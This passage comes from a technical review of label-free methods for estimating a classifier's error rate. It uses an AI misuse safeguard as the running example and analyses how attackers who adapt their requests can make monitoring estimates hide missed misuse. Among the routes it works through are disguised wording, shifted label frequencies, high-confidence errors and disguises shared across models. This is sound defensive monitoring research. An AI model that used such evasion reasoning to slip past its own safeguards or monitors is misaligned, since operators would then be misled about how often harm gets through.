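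The "almost" in their title reflects the assumption that the true labels are no worse than the critic. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the bound holds, apart from the sampling term. The theorem supplies the allowance for sampling, and the rest of the support is empirical, since the condition held in nearly all their experiments. Stating the assumption openly helps show in advance where it is likely to fail. Some training methods deliberately make source and target features indistinguishable, which prevents the critic from treating the two differently, whatever the true labels are. Those methods account for the few violations.

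The bound is also hard to use for a rare class. Misuse makes up 0.1% of traffic in the running example, so a ceiling on overall error doesn't usefully limit the miss rate until the ceiling is well below 0.1%. The sampling term alone is about 2.7%. Reducing it to 0.1% would take about 7.5 million inputs from each distribution, and all the source inputs would need labels.

The table lists what each method requires. Only the disagreement discrepancy gives a bound.

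| Method | Data needed | Trains a new model on the traffic? | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Target outputs | No | Average confidence equals accuracy on the target |
| Difference of confidences | Labelled source, target outputs | No | The model is as overconfident on the target as on the source |
| ATC | Labelled source, target outputs | No | On the target, correct predictions below the threshold equal errors above it |
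| Importance weighting | Labelled source, target inputs | Only a classifier that separates source from target | Covariate shift, and the source covers every kind of target input |
| PAPE | Labelled source, target inputs and outputs | Only a classifier that separates source from target | As for importance weighting, and the weighted calibration is accurate |
| Black-box shift estimation | Labelled source, target predictions | No | Label shift, and the model's predictions distinguish the classes |
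| SEES | Labelled source, target features and predictions | No, it fits weights | Only the labels and a few features shift, and the other features distinguish the classes |
| Disagreement of two models | Two models trained on the same source data, their target outputs | No | The votes of such models are calibrated on the target |
| Agreement-on-the-line | Many models, labelled source, their target outputs | No | Accuracy and agreement follow the same line |
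| Adapted checking model (Lee and colleagues) | Deployed model, target inputs | Yes | After adaptation and nudging, disagreement tracks the deployed model's errors |
| Self-training ensembles | Labelled source, target inputs | Yes | The checking models are right where the deployed model is right, and right or divided where it errs |
| Regression on a distance | Several labelled shifts, source and target inputs | No, except when the distance comes from a classifier | The new shift does as much damage per unit of distance as the old ones |
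| Projection Norm | Source and target inputs, plus labelled shifts to get an error rate | Yes | Parameter distance rises with error in the same way as on earlier shifts |
| Disagreement discrepancy (upper bound) | Labelled source, target inputs | Yes, a linear critic | The true labels are no worse for the model than the critic |

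## How accurate are they on natural shifts and on inputs chosen to cause errors?

Good label-free estimators come within about five percentage points of the true error rate on most natural shifts, but the same estimators have been off by 30 points or more on images that people selected or altered to make a model fail. In one test, several of them predicted no errors for a network that got every image wrong. The evidence on chosen inputs is thin and comes mainly from two papers on image classifiers, published in 2021 and 2022. But both papers also tested the same estimators on shifts not chosen to cause errors, so differences between methods or research groups can't explain the contrast.

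Most researchers score an estimator by its mean absolute error. If a model's accuracy is 70% on one dataset and 60% on another, and the estimates are 73% and 55%, the estimator is off by 4 points on average. Some instead report R², which measures how much of the variation in true accuracy across datasets a straight-line fit to the estimator's scores explains. R² is less strict, because an estimator that is ten points too high on every dataset can still have a perfect R².

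### The early record on natural shifts

In 2022, Garg and colleagues compared several estimators on a wide range of shifts, using the target labels only to check the estimates. The table gives some of their results as mean absolute errors in percentage points, after the usual rescaling of each model's confidence on source data. ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs, and CIFAR-10 contains small images in ten classes.

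| Task | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement of two models | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 11.0 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| New subpopulations, easier set | 21.6 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 6.6 |
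| New subpopulations, harder set | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC did best in every row, but its inventors ran the comparison. Among the first five rows, its worst result was on toxic comments, the task most like a safeguard's. Garg and colleagues summarise ATC's error on this family of benchmarks as 0.4 to 5.8 points, which excludes the 7.1 in the table.

The rescaling matters a lot for some methods. Without it, average confidence was off by 18.1 points on ImageNet instead of 6.0.

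In the last two rows, the target contains new kinds within a familiar class, as when a network that learned "bird" from robins and owls is tested on ducks. (These rows also include some artificial corruptions.) Nobody chose the new kinds to cause errors, but every method did much worse on them. Labelled examples of other shifts helped only partly. On one dataset of this type, a regression fitted to shifts among the familiar kinds cut the error of difference of confidences from 24 points to 13, while ATC was off by 10 without any regression. A safeguard faces the same kind of shift whenever a new type of misuse appears, even if nobody designed that misuse to evade the safeguard.

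Guillory and colleagues had tested twelve ImageNet networks a year earlier, on natural shifts that included newly collected photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. The networks lost 23 points of accuracy on average, so an estimate that assumed no change would have been off by that much. Average confidence was off by 9.2 points and difference of confidences by 5.0, using a regression fitted to artificially corrupted images. Accuracy was hardest to estimate on sketches and renditions.

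The distance measures did well on new types of artificial corruption, where the Fréchet distance and difference of confidences were both off by 3.9 points. On these natural shifts, the distance measures were unreliable, and none of them beat plain average confidence.

Estimates were less reliable for text than for images. Yu and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, language models much smaller than current ones, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Projection Norm had an average R² of 0.60 and ATC 0.52, compared with 0.97 and 0.94 for images in 100 classes. Researchers looking for weaknesses in language models created some of the text datasets, such as HANS and BREAK-NLI. Inputs chosen to cause errors may therefore explain part of the gap, but the R² values pool these datasets with ordinary ones, so it's hard to tell how much.

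### Photographs selected because they fool classifiers

Guillory and colleagues also ran their twelve networks on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues kept because standard classifiers got them wrong. The networks' accuracy was 74 to 92 points lower than on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with an average drop of 87 points.

Difference of confidences was off by 38.9 points on this set, almost eight times its error on natural shifts, and average confidence was off by 47.6. When Guillory and colleagues fitted the regression to natural shifts instead of artificial corruptions, the error of difference of confidences fell to 29.3 points. A closely related method that uses entropy was off by 37.1, and all the other methods that need a regression still did worse than average confidence.

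The paper's abstract states that difference of confidences outperforms other methods "across synthetic, natural, and adversarial distribution shifts". That ranking is correct, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the method works on adversarial shift, and an accuracy estimate that is off by 39 points is not useful. The body of the paper is clearer about this and states that every method has its largest errors on ImageNet-A.

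The method still predicted a large drop on ImageNet-A. If the true drop averaged 87 points and the estimates were off by 38.9, the predicted drop must have averaged at least 48 points, enough to alarm an operator. Part of the increase in error comes from the larger drop. Relative to the drop, the error roughly doubled, from about 22% on natural shifts to about 45% on ImageNet-A.

That alarm depends on every input coming from ImageNet-A. If only one input in 100 did and the rest were ordinary, the predicted drop would shrink to about half a percentage point, far less than the method's usual error on natural shifts.

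### Images altered to fool a network

Yu and colleagues tested a more extreme shift. They made small, computed changes, at 14 strengths, to each CIFAR-10 test image so that the network would misclassify it. To turn each method's score into an error rate, they fitted a line to versions of the same images with 18 types of artificial corruption, such as snow and motion blur. These corruptions were chosen without regard to the network's mistakes, and average confidence, ATC and Projection Norm all did well on them, with an average R² between 0.90 and 0.94.

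The next table shows the true error rate and the error rate each method predicted, in percent. The first row is for unaltered images, and the alterations get stronger down the table.

| True error | Average confidence | ATC | Disagreement of two models | Projection Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 31.4 | 19.3 | 14.6 | 16.0 | 7.2 |
| 67.0 | 17.4 | 12.0 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
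| 87.4 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 24.6 | 28.7 |
| 96.0 | −0.3 | 1.3 | 18.4 | 31.8 |
| 99.9 | −6.2 | −2.2 | −0.3 | 26.4 |
| 100.0 | −6.5 | −2.4 | below 0 | 28.1 |

The error estimates from average confidence and ATC rise at first and then fall as the attack gets stronger. When the network misclassifies 96% of the images, both methods predict fewer errors than for unaltered images. The predictions can even be negative, because the network is more confident on strongly altered images than on ordinary ones and the fitted line then extends below zero.

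Disagreement between two models still indicates error under slightly stronger alterations, probably because weak alterations aimed at one network don't always fool the other, while strong ones do.

Yu and colleagues describe Projection Norm as the only method with non-trivial performance on these images. This is fair for the strongest alterations, where it predicted an error of 28.1% and the other methods predicted errors below zero. But at the weakest alteration it did worst of the four, predicting 7.2% when the true error was 31.4%. Its estimate stays between 24% and 32% while the true error climbs from 87% to 100%, so it can show that something is wrong but gives little idea of how large the error is. Across all strengths tested, its root-mean-square error was 66 points, against 89 to 95 for the others.

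Yu and colleagues designed the attack to fool the model, and they state that they did not optimise the images to evade detection. The confidence-based estimates failed anyway, as a side effect. The researchers had full access to the model and could compute the changes directly, which someone typing requests into a commercial service usually can't do. The test also covers only one dataset of small images, so it shows that the failure can happen but doesn't measure how often.

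### A change that affects only the estimator

On ImageNet-A and the altered images, the model's errors increased much faster than the estimates did. An estimator can also lose accuracy when the inputs change in a way that is irrelevant to the model's task. In *To Annotate or Not?*, Elsahar and Gallé (2019) trained networks to classify reviews as positive or negative. They used 23 domains: 21 Amazon product categories, Yelp reviews and IMDB film reviews. Training on one domain and testing on another gives 23 × 22 = 506 pairs. For each pair, they predicted the drop in accuracy with a regression fitted to other domains.

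They then repeated the experiment with a tag at the start of every review, one tag for the source domain and another for the target. The tag has nothing to do with whether a review is positive, but it makes the two domains trivially easy to tell apart. These are the mean absolute errors in percentage points:

| Method | Without the tag | With the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the average drop | 5.20 | 4.35 |
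| Domain distance, from the text | 2.51 | 4.35 |
| Domain distance, from the network's internal features | 2.15 | 4.60 |
| Calibrated confidence | 2.67 | 2.81 |

The distance methods measure how well a classifier can separate the two domains. With the tag, a classifier working from the text separates every pair perfectly, so all pairs are the same distance apart and the regression can only predict the average drop. Methods that use the network's internal features should have been less affected, since those features need not retain a tag that is useless for the task. This was mostly true for deep networks, and the damage was concentrated in very shallow ones. Even so, the method that had been best overall became slightly worse than guessing the average.

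The error of calibrated confidence barely changed, rising from 2.67 to 2.81 points. Guessing the average had become more accurate, so the error of calibrated confidence went from about half of the guess's error to about two-thirds.

Nobody chose the tags or the reviews for the errors they would cause, though Elsahar and Gallé call the tag an "adversarial domain-shift". A new page header or a change of file format could have the same effect by accident, making a distance-based monitor useless without making the model any worse. The test is evidence that these estimators can be fragile, and that confidence is less fragile than distance to this kind of change. It isn't evidence that confidence stays accurate under attack, and the altered images show that it may not.

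### Why natural shifts are easier

Confidence can be used to estimate accuracy when whatever makes the inputs harder also lowers the model's confidence. Blur, an odd camera angle or an unfamiliar style of writing often does both. Choosing inputs because the model gets them wrong breaks this connection.

Suppose a calibrated model classifies 10,000 photographs, with 95% confidence in 8,000 of its answers and 60% confidence in the other 2,000. It therefore makes 400 errors in the first group and 800 in the second. The photographs could then get harder, so that half of them fall in each group, or someone could keep only the original photographs that the model misclassified.

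| | Answers at 95% | Answers at 60% | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 8,000 | 2,000 | 88% | 88% |
| Harder photographs | 5,000 | 5,000 | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Only the errors | 400 | 800 | 71.7% | 0% |

On the harder photographs, answers given with 95% confidence are still right 95% of the time, so average confidence matches accuracy. When someone keeps only the errors, even the answers given with 95% confidence are all wrong. Average confidence falls because errors are more common among uncertain answers, but it falls by only 16 points while accuracy falls by 88. On ImageNet-A, confidence also falls, but by far too little to match the drop in accuracy.

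Computed alterations can make the estimates less accurate than selecting photographs the model gets wrong does. Selection is limited to existing errors, many of which the model makes with low confidence, but someone who alters an image can keep changing it until the model is more confident in the wrong answer than it would be on an ordinary image.

Real natural shifts are less tidy than the one in the middle row of the table. Networks usually become overconfident, so average confidence was off by 9 points on the natural shifts Guillory and colleagues tested. But confidence and accuracy still moved in the same direction, and a correction learned from earlier shifts could remove about half of the error.

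#### Many small random changes

Another explanation concerns averaging. The statisticians Jeong and Rothenhäusler model a natural shift as the combined effect of many small random changes to a population. Suppose a service receives 400 equally common kinds of request, and an estimator puts the error rate 20 points too high for half of them and 20 points too low for the other half. On the source data these mistakes cancel out, so the overall estimate is right.

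Next month, the share of each kind goes up or down at random, typically by half. The mistakes no longer cancel exactly, but since the changes have nothing to do with the estimator's mistakes, they still mostly cancel. The overall estimate will typically be off by

$$\frac{0.5 \times 20}{\sqrt{400}} = 0.5 \text{ points}.$$

Someone who sends only the kinds of request for which the estimated error rate is too low can make it wrong by the full 20 points, without knowing anything about the estimator. Anyone who searches for requests that the model gets wrong will tend to find these kinds, because the model errs on them more often than the estimator predicts.

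The random-change model describes some natural shifts well and others poorly. If every shift were a sum of small changes unrelated to the classifier's errors, accuracy would rise about as often as it fell, and never by much, but Guillory and colleagues' networks lost 23 points of accuracy on average. Moving from photographs to sketches is one large change that affects nearly every image in the same way, so its effects don't average out. The model also doesn't fit shifts that introduce subpopulations absent from the source data. It is more plausible for month-to-month drift at a single service, where operators would most often use an estimator.

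### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

More recent benchmarks cover more methods and more realistic tasks, and they show several failures on natural shift alone. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (2025), Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues trained classifiers to detect three conditions in chest X-rays from each of three large collections, which covered different patients. They then estimated each classifier's performance on new X-rays from the same collection and on X-rays from the other two. The accuracy estimates were off by about 0.7 points within a collection and about 5 points across collections.

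Hospitals need to know a model's precision and recall (one minus the miss rate) more than its accuracy, so Flühmann and colleagues extended ATC and difference of confidences to estimate both from the estimated numbers of true and false positives and negatives. Their extended ATC did best overall across collections. The only earlier method for estimating these quantities, which sums the model's own confidence, was much worse for recall than for accuracy and failed badly for precision.

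They also simulated two shifts to see when the estimators would fail. For the first, they added white bars to the training images so that the bars usually appeared with disease, then changed how often this was true in the test images. A network that relies on the bars performs worse when they become misleading. The estimates fell as performance declined, but they were still too high. When the bars became more reliable than in training, the estimates were too low.

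The second simulation changed only how common the disease was, from 38% of patients to between 5% and 95%. Flühmann and colleagues found that every method struggled. The extended methods were the best at estimating metrics that depend on prevalence, such as precision, but they also estimated that recall had changed when it hadn't. The simpler versions estimated recall well but got precision wrong. If an operator used these methods to monitor a safeguard, an ordinary rise or fall in misuse could look like a change in the miss rate, or the reverse, depending on the version used.

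Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared twelve measures across many networks and image datasets in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*. The best was the *nuclear norm* of the model's output probabilities, a number that is high when the model is confident about each image and spreads its predictions over many classes. Its average R² was 0.98, compared with 0.89 for ATC and 0.87 for difference of confidences.

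The averages hide large differences between networks. In bird species identification, ATC had an R² of 0.97 for one network and 0.46 for another. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, its R² ranged from 0.41 to 0.98. Validating ATC on one model is therefore only limited evidence that it will be reliable on another.

The nuclear norm was more consistent, but Deng and colleagues found that it became less reliable once the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one. Average confidence and difference of confidences worked well down to a ratio of 0.1, the most extreme tested. In the running example, misuse is 0.001 times as common as benign traffic.

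Deng and colleagues included ImageNet-A in a second experiment, which ranked different models by their accuracy on the same unlabelled images. On ImageNet-A, the rank correlation was 0.88 for difference of confidences and 0.83 for ATC, where 1 means the order is exactly right. Both scored about 0.99 on newly collected ImageNet photographs. Two measures based only on the spread of predictions had correlations of −0.55 and −0.21, meaning they tended to rank more accurate models lower.

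The correlations of 0.88 and 0.83 measure how well the estimates rank models, while the errors of 30 to 40 points in Guillory and colleagues' experiment measure how far the estimates are from the true accuracy. Ranking is easier, because the order can be correct even if every estimate is 40 points too high. A developer choosing between models could use such a ranking, but an operator who wants to know how often one deployed model fails could not.

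Natural shifts are easier on average than inputs selected for errors, but ranking was harder for some methods on certain natural shifts than on ImageNet-A. On slides of tissue that may contain tumours, from a hospital that wasn't in the training data, the correlation was 0.11 for ATC and 0.05 for difference of confidences, which is close to a random order. It was 0.77 for the nuclear norm.

In June 2026, Li, Zhao and colleagues described a method called FRAP in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*. FRAP combines the deployed model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model that matches images to text, and uses the combination in place of the missing labels. They argue that methods that rely only on the deployed model inherit its biases when the inputs shift.

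The paper tested FRAP on natural shifts, new subpopulations and artificial corruptions. With CLIP as the outside model, FRAP's estimates were off by 6.53 points on average, compared with 6.72 for the next-best method. With SigLIP as the outside model, FRAP was off by 7.32 points and did worse than that method. A lead of 0.19 points that depends on the choice of outside model is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the improvements as consistent and substantial. FRAP was the best method on 6 of 18 datasets. None of the datasets contained attacked inputs, but an outside model might still be valuable against attacks if inputs that fool the deployed model don't also fool the outside one.

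There appear to be no published tests since 2022 of how accurately these methods estimate error rates on attacked inputs, and none from any year on attempts to misuse a large language model. The closest substitute is Garg and colleagues' result on toxic comments, where ATC was off by 7.1 points without any attack. ATC's smallest error on a natural shift was 0.8 points, on ImageNet, but in the running example an error of just half a point was enough to hide a complete failure of the safeguard.

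## Which assumptions survive an adversary who adapts?

None of the standard assumptions about misuse traffic holds reliably once people can change their requests in response to the safeguard. Assumptions about benign traffic and about features that are too hard to fake hold up better. Without published tests on real misuse, these judgments have to rely mostly on working out what an attacker can change and how hard each change is.

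### What the attacker is trying to do

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treat spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. In the terms of a safeguard, someone has a request $x$ that the safeguard would flag and can send a different version $x'$ instead. If $B$ is the gain from getting a request through and $W(x, x')$ is the cost of the change, the adversary picks the version that maximises

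$$B \cdot \mathbf{1}[x' \text{ passes}] - W(x, x').$$

The cost $W$ is the sum of the costs of changing each feature, and it includes lost usefulness. A spammer gains nothing from an email so heavily altered that it no longer helps sell the product. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost version that passes and uses it if $W$ is less than $B$.

Suppose a successful request is worth $10 to someone, and three disguises would get it past the safeguard, at costs of $2, $6 and $12. They use the $2 disguise. If the operator retrains the safeguard to catch it, they switch to the $6 one. Disguising the request stops being worthwhile only when the operator catches that one too. Until then, improving the safeguard changes what misuse looks like but doesn't make it unprofitable.

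An attacker can sometimes evade a classifier with small changes. Biggio and colleagues trained eight spam filters on a public email collection. The filters differed in their learning method and in whether they used 1,000 words or as many as 20,000. A simulated spammer with full knowledge of the filter then added or obscured a limited number of words in each message. Without an attack, all eight filters performed about equally well. With 30 to 50 words changed per message, depending on the filter, every spam message in the test got through.

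An adversary has more to lose from other changes. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a spam message that contains a link to malware. The spammer can reword the message freely, but removing the link defeats its purpose. The paper's opposite example is the number of books in a family's home, which predicts success at school. If schools used it for admissions, parents could fill the attic with unread books. Both features may predict well in the source data, but those data don't show which one will still predict well once people know that it matters.

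These models assume that the attacker finds the best response. Dalvi and colleagues also assume that each side knows the other's costs, which they concede is unlikely in practice. Real attackers will often do worse than the models predict, so the models show how an assumption can fail but not how often it does.

#### Traffic that depends on the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem at the population level. It replaces the fixed target distribution with $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. Strategic classification is a special case, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) counts adversarial attacks as another. Deployment can change both the mix of inputs and the probability of each outcome given the input (*The Stability of Online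 Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, 2026).

Dalvi and colleagues had already objected that learning methods for drifting data don't solve the adversarial problem, because those methods let the data change over time but not in response to the classifier. This objection may not apply to every assumption behind label-free estimators, so each one needs checking separately. The covariate shift assumption, for instance, allows the mix of inputs to change for any reason, so an attack doesn't automatically violate it.

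Average confidence may still work if the model is what Perdomo and colleagues call *performatively stable*, meaning that it is already the best model for the traffic its own deployment produces. Its predictions are then calibrated on that traffic, as average confidence requires. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point) and if a small change to the model has only a small effect on the traffic. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

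An operator without labels can't use this route, since each round of retraining needs labels from the latest traffic. Deep networks also don't have strongly convex losses. The framework further assumes that a given model produces the same distribution whenever the operator deploys it, and attackers who keep learning break this assumption. An unchanged safeguard may face quite different requests in June than in March, because people have spent three months learning what passes.

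### Covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the probability of each label given the input stays the same. This holds for some attacks on image classifiers. A photograph of a dragonfly still shows a dragonfly when someone selects it because a network misclassifies it.

Importance weighting can work even when an attacker selects the inputs, provided the source contains enough examples of what the attacker sends. Suppose 1% of source photographs show dragonflies on leaves and the network gets 80% of those wrong. If an attacker sends nothing else, each such photograph in the source gets a weight of 100, every other photograph gets zero, and the estimated error rate is correctly 80%. With 10,000 labelled source photographs, the estimate rests on 100 examples. But if the attacker finds a kind of photograph that makes up one in 100,000 of the source, the sample probably contains no examples to reweight.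 Images with computed alterations are a worse problem, because they don't occur among natural photographs at all. An attacker gains by moving to inputs that the source doesn't cover, where the method has no information.

#### The same words with a different purpose

Also, the text of a request often isn't enough to tell whether it is misuse. A question about the weaknesses of a common type of lock may come from a locksmith, a novelist or a burglar.

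Suppose a service received 1,000 copies of such a question last month, 10 of them from people who intended harm. Word then spreads among such people that the service answers it, and this month 100 more of them ask. The service now receives 1,100 copies, of which 110 are misuse. The probability of misuse given the text has risen from 1% to 10%, but the wording and the model's outputs are unchanged. A covariate-shift estimator applies the old 1% to the new total and estimates 11 misuse requests instead of 110. If the safeguard lets the question through, it misses all 110.

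Nobody has to change a word to disguise this attack. The unlabelled data shows only that one question has become 10% more common, which a newspaper article about burglaries could also cause.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) studies a setting with the same mathematical form, in which the published prediction changes the outcomes but not the distribution of features. In its example, a prediction of heart disease from age and smoking history may lead to treatment that prevents the disease, but it can't change how long the patient has already smoked. In the lock example, the safeguard's decision to answer changes who asks but not the text.

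An operator could avoid the problem by defining misuse from the text alone. A reviewer would then give every copy of the lock question the same label, and the probability of the label given the text would be stable. But the miss rate would measure compliance with a content policy, and it could stay at 10% while the harm done through permitted questions grew tenfold.

#### Disguised requests

Rewording misuse requests also breaks the covariate shift assumption, even if every new wording already appears in the source. In the earlier example of long and short requests, half of the source requests were misuse, 90% of the misuse and 30% of the benign requests were long, and the safeguard flagged every long request. Suppose misusers shorten their requests until only 30% are long, the same share as for benign requests.

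Long requests are now 30% of the traffic. If covariate shift held, the safeguard would still be wrong about 25% of long requests and 12.5% of short ones, so the estimated error rate is $0.3 \times 0.25 + 0.7 \times 0.125 \approx 16\%$. The safeguard actually misses 70% of the misuse and flags 30% of the benign requests, so its error rate is 50%. The source error rate was 20%, so the safeguard appears to the operator to have improved. The estimate is wrong because it relies on source data in which short requests were mostly benign, and the misuse has since moved to short requests.

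A label-shift estimator would put misuse at zero on the same traffic, since 30% is just the share of long requests among benign users.

### Label shift

Label shift assumes that misuse looks the same as in the source data and that only its frequency changes. An adversary who disguises requests violates that assumption.

In a later week of the running example, misuse triples to 3,000 requests and the catch rate falls from 90% to 30%, while the false-flag rate stays at 0.1%. The estimator has only the number of flags to go on, and it recovers the share of misuse by solving the equation for two classes:

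$$\text{misuse share} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false-flag rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false-flag rate}} = \frac{0.001897 - 0.001}{0.9 - 0.001} \approx 0.0010.$$

| | Source week | Later week, in fact | Later week, as estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse requests | 1,000 | 3,000 | 998 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 30% | 90% (assumed) |
| Misuse caught | 900 | 900 | 898 |
| Misuse missed | 100 | 2,100 | 100 |
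| False flags | 999 | 997 | 999 |
| Total flags | 1,899 | 1,897 | 1,897 |

The number of flags has changed by only two, when random weekly variation would be around 44. The estimate is about 1,000 misuse requests and 100 misses, but the true number of misses is 2,100.

The attackers didn't have to balance the two changes carefully. Biggio and colleagues model each class under attack as a mixture of samples the adversary has manipulated and samples nobody has touched, and they assume that only the untouched samples keep their old distribution. In this example, the original 1,000 misuse requests can continue as before, with 900 caught and 100 missed, while another 2,000 arrive in a disguise that always evades detection. These add 2,000 misses and no flags. The total number of flags falls by two only because the number of requests is fixed at a million, which leaves 2,000 fewer benign requests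 to flag falsely.

If misuse had stayed at 1,000 requests while the catch rate fell to 30%, the result would have been more misleading in one respect, because estimated misuse would have fallen by two-thirds in the week that attackers learned to evade the safeguard. The safeguard would have raised 1,299 flags, and the estimator would have put misuse at 333 requests and misses at 33, when the true number of misses was 700.

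The method could use the whole distribution of the safeguard's scores instead of a count of flags. That would help if the disguised requests had unusual scores, but not if they scored like benign ones.

The benign half of the assumption is more likely to hold. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the adversary can't alter innocent inputs, so the false-flag rate should carry over from the source apart from natural drift. There are two exceptions. Biggio and colleagues include attacks meant to get legitimate users blocked, and Hardt and colleagues' contestants are not necessarily malicious. Honest people also learn to rephrase questions that the safeguard refuses.

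*Sparse joint shift*, the weaker assumption behind Chen and colleagues' estimator, allows the labels and a few features to shift together. It can still hold when an attacker changes only wording, if the operator also records features such as account age and payment history, and if those still separate misuse from benign use. But the attacker decides which features shift, so the assumption is plausible only if at least half of the features are too hard for the attacker to change, and the operator needs evidence of this from outside the traffic.

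### Stable confidence

Confidence-based estimators assume either that a given level of confidence corresponds to the same accuracy as it did before the shift, or that the mistakes on either side of a threshold still cancel out. An attacker can break either assumption by adding inputs that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

Average thresholded confidence, for example, gave an estimated error rate of 18% when 1,800 of 10,000 inputs fell below its threshold. Suppose that estimate was correct, and an attacker then adds 500 inputs that the model gets wrong with high confidence. Each one raises the true error rate but lowers the estimate, because it adds to the total number of inputs without falling below the threshold. The true rate rises to 21.9% (2,300 errors among 10,500 inputs), while the estimate falls to 17.1% (1,800 of 10,500).

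In *Aries*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this weakness in their own method. Aries runs each input through the network 50 times, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and records how often the most common answer comes up. An input whose answer keeps changing is probably close to the *decision boundary*, where the network switches from one class to another. Aries sorts labelled inputs into groups by this measure, finds the network's accuracy in each group, and applies those accuracies to unlabelled inputs. It makes a second estimate from the share of inputs on which all 50 answers agree, and averages the two.

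On 13 kinds of artificial image corruption, the estimated accuracy was within 2.6 percentage points of the true accuracy for all four networks tested. But Hu and colleagues write that a strong attack could push inputs towards or away from the boundary, which would invalidate what the method has learned. They say all methods share this concern, and they leave defending against such attacks as an open problem.

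Aries may be more vulnerable to an adaptive attacker than its small errors suggest. For one network on the harder of two datasets, its two estimates were off by an average of 7.1 and 7.2 points. Averaging the two reduced the error to 0.3 points, because the first is usually too high and the second usually too low. An attacker who moves inputs away from the decision boundary raises both estimates, so their errors would no longer offset each other.

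Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), and later work on calibration attacks, showed that an attacker can distort a classifier's confidence without changing its predictions, and therefore its accuracy. Yu and colleagues found that images altered only to cause errors also made the network more confident than usual, so an attacker may raise confidence without trying to. The main obstacle for someone misusing a commercial service is that they can normally see whether a request succeeded but not the model's confidence score. This makes it harder to raise confidence on purpose, but it doesn't protect against attacks that raise it as a side effect.

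### Models that make different mistakes

Disagreement methods depend on a second model that is right where the first is wrong. If the two models' errors were independent, these methods would still work fairly well under attack, because inputs chosen to fool one model would fool the other no more often than usual.

Suppose the operator of the running example adds a second safeguard with the same error rates and independent errors. In an ordinary week, the two disagree on about 2,000 benign requests, because one raises a false flag, and on about 180 misuse requests. Then 2,000 disguised requests arrive, and all of them pass the first safeguard. If the second still catches 90% of them, it adds 1,800 disagreements, and the weekly total rises from about 2,200 to about 4,000, which any operator would notice. If the disguise also works on the second safeguard, so that it catches only 5%, there are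 100 more disagreements, which a minor change in benign traffic could also produce.

Which of these is closer to the truth depends on why the disguise works. A disguise that exploits a quirk of the first model may fail on the second, but one that makes the request resemble ordinary benign use will probably work on both, especially if the models have similar training data. Disagreement between models on Yu and colleagues' images followed this pattern. It rose under weak alterations and fell sharply under strong ones.

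If the second model never blocks a request, people outside the company get no feedback from it, so they can't test their disguises against it. They can still fool it, but only through weaknesses it happens to share with the first model.

Some checking models, such as self-training ensembles, also train on the new traffic, including requests that attackers wrote. This gives attackers a way to influence the estimator that the simpler methods don't. Biggio and colleagues distinguish *exploratory* attacks, which exploit a finished classifier, from *causative* ones, which influence what a classifier learns. Two thousand requests in a million may have little influence on the estimator, but an attacker who can easily send more could increase that influence.

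### Trends learned from earlier shifts

Regression methods and agreement-on-the-line both work only if the next shift follows a pattern seen in earlier ones. Garg and colleagues object that, even without an adversary, regression methods require an engineer to know what kind of shift is coming before collecting suitable examples.

An adversary has a reason to break the pattern. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the adversary looks for the change that takes the least effort and still gets past the classifier, which will often be a small one. The search therefore favours shifts that do unusually large damage for their size, and distance-based estimators will underestimate that damage. The underestimate is worse when the adversary's inputs are rare. In the running example, the 2,000 disguised requests are 0.2% of the traffic and the rest is the same as before, so most distances between the two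 datasets will barely change, however strange those requests are.

Agreement-on-the-line can fail when an attack targets one particular model. A natural shift, such as a move from photographs to sketches, tends to affect all models in a similar way, which is why their accuracies fall on a line. In the earlier example, the line predicted 80% accuracy on the target for a model with 90% on the source. If someone finds inputs that fool this model and few others, its accuracy might drop to 40% while the other models agree with one another as much as before. The line would hardly change, so the prediction would stay near 80%. The operator could notice that this model agrees with the others much less than the line implies, but the line would still give the wrong accuracy. An attack that fooled all the models in the same way would not produce this warning.

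### A critic strong enough to expose the errors

Rosenfeld and Garg's upper bound comes closest to surviving an adversary who adapts, because its critic already searches for labels that would give the model high error on the target.

They defend their assumption that the true labels are no worse than the critic's by noting that the worst possible labels would mean an accuracy of exactly 0%, and they question whether that ever happens. Accuracy had fallen to exactly 0% the year before, on the images that Yu and colleagues altered most strongly. People who misuse a service respond to the model by definition, and they influence both the inputs and the labels by choosing what to request and for what purpose.

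A critic can still find their errors if the disguised requests differ from source requests in some feature that it uses. Imitation removes those differences. Rosenfeld and Garg show that any critic with discrepancy $\Delta$ also provides a way to tell source inputs from target inputs, with accuracy

$$\frac{1 + \Delta}{2}.$$

So if no available classifier can separate the two datasets with more than 55% accuracy, no critic can reach a discrepancy above 10 percentage points. The bound would then put the error rate at most 10 points, plus the allowance for sampling, above its source value, whatever the true labels were.

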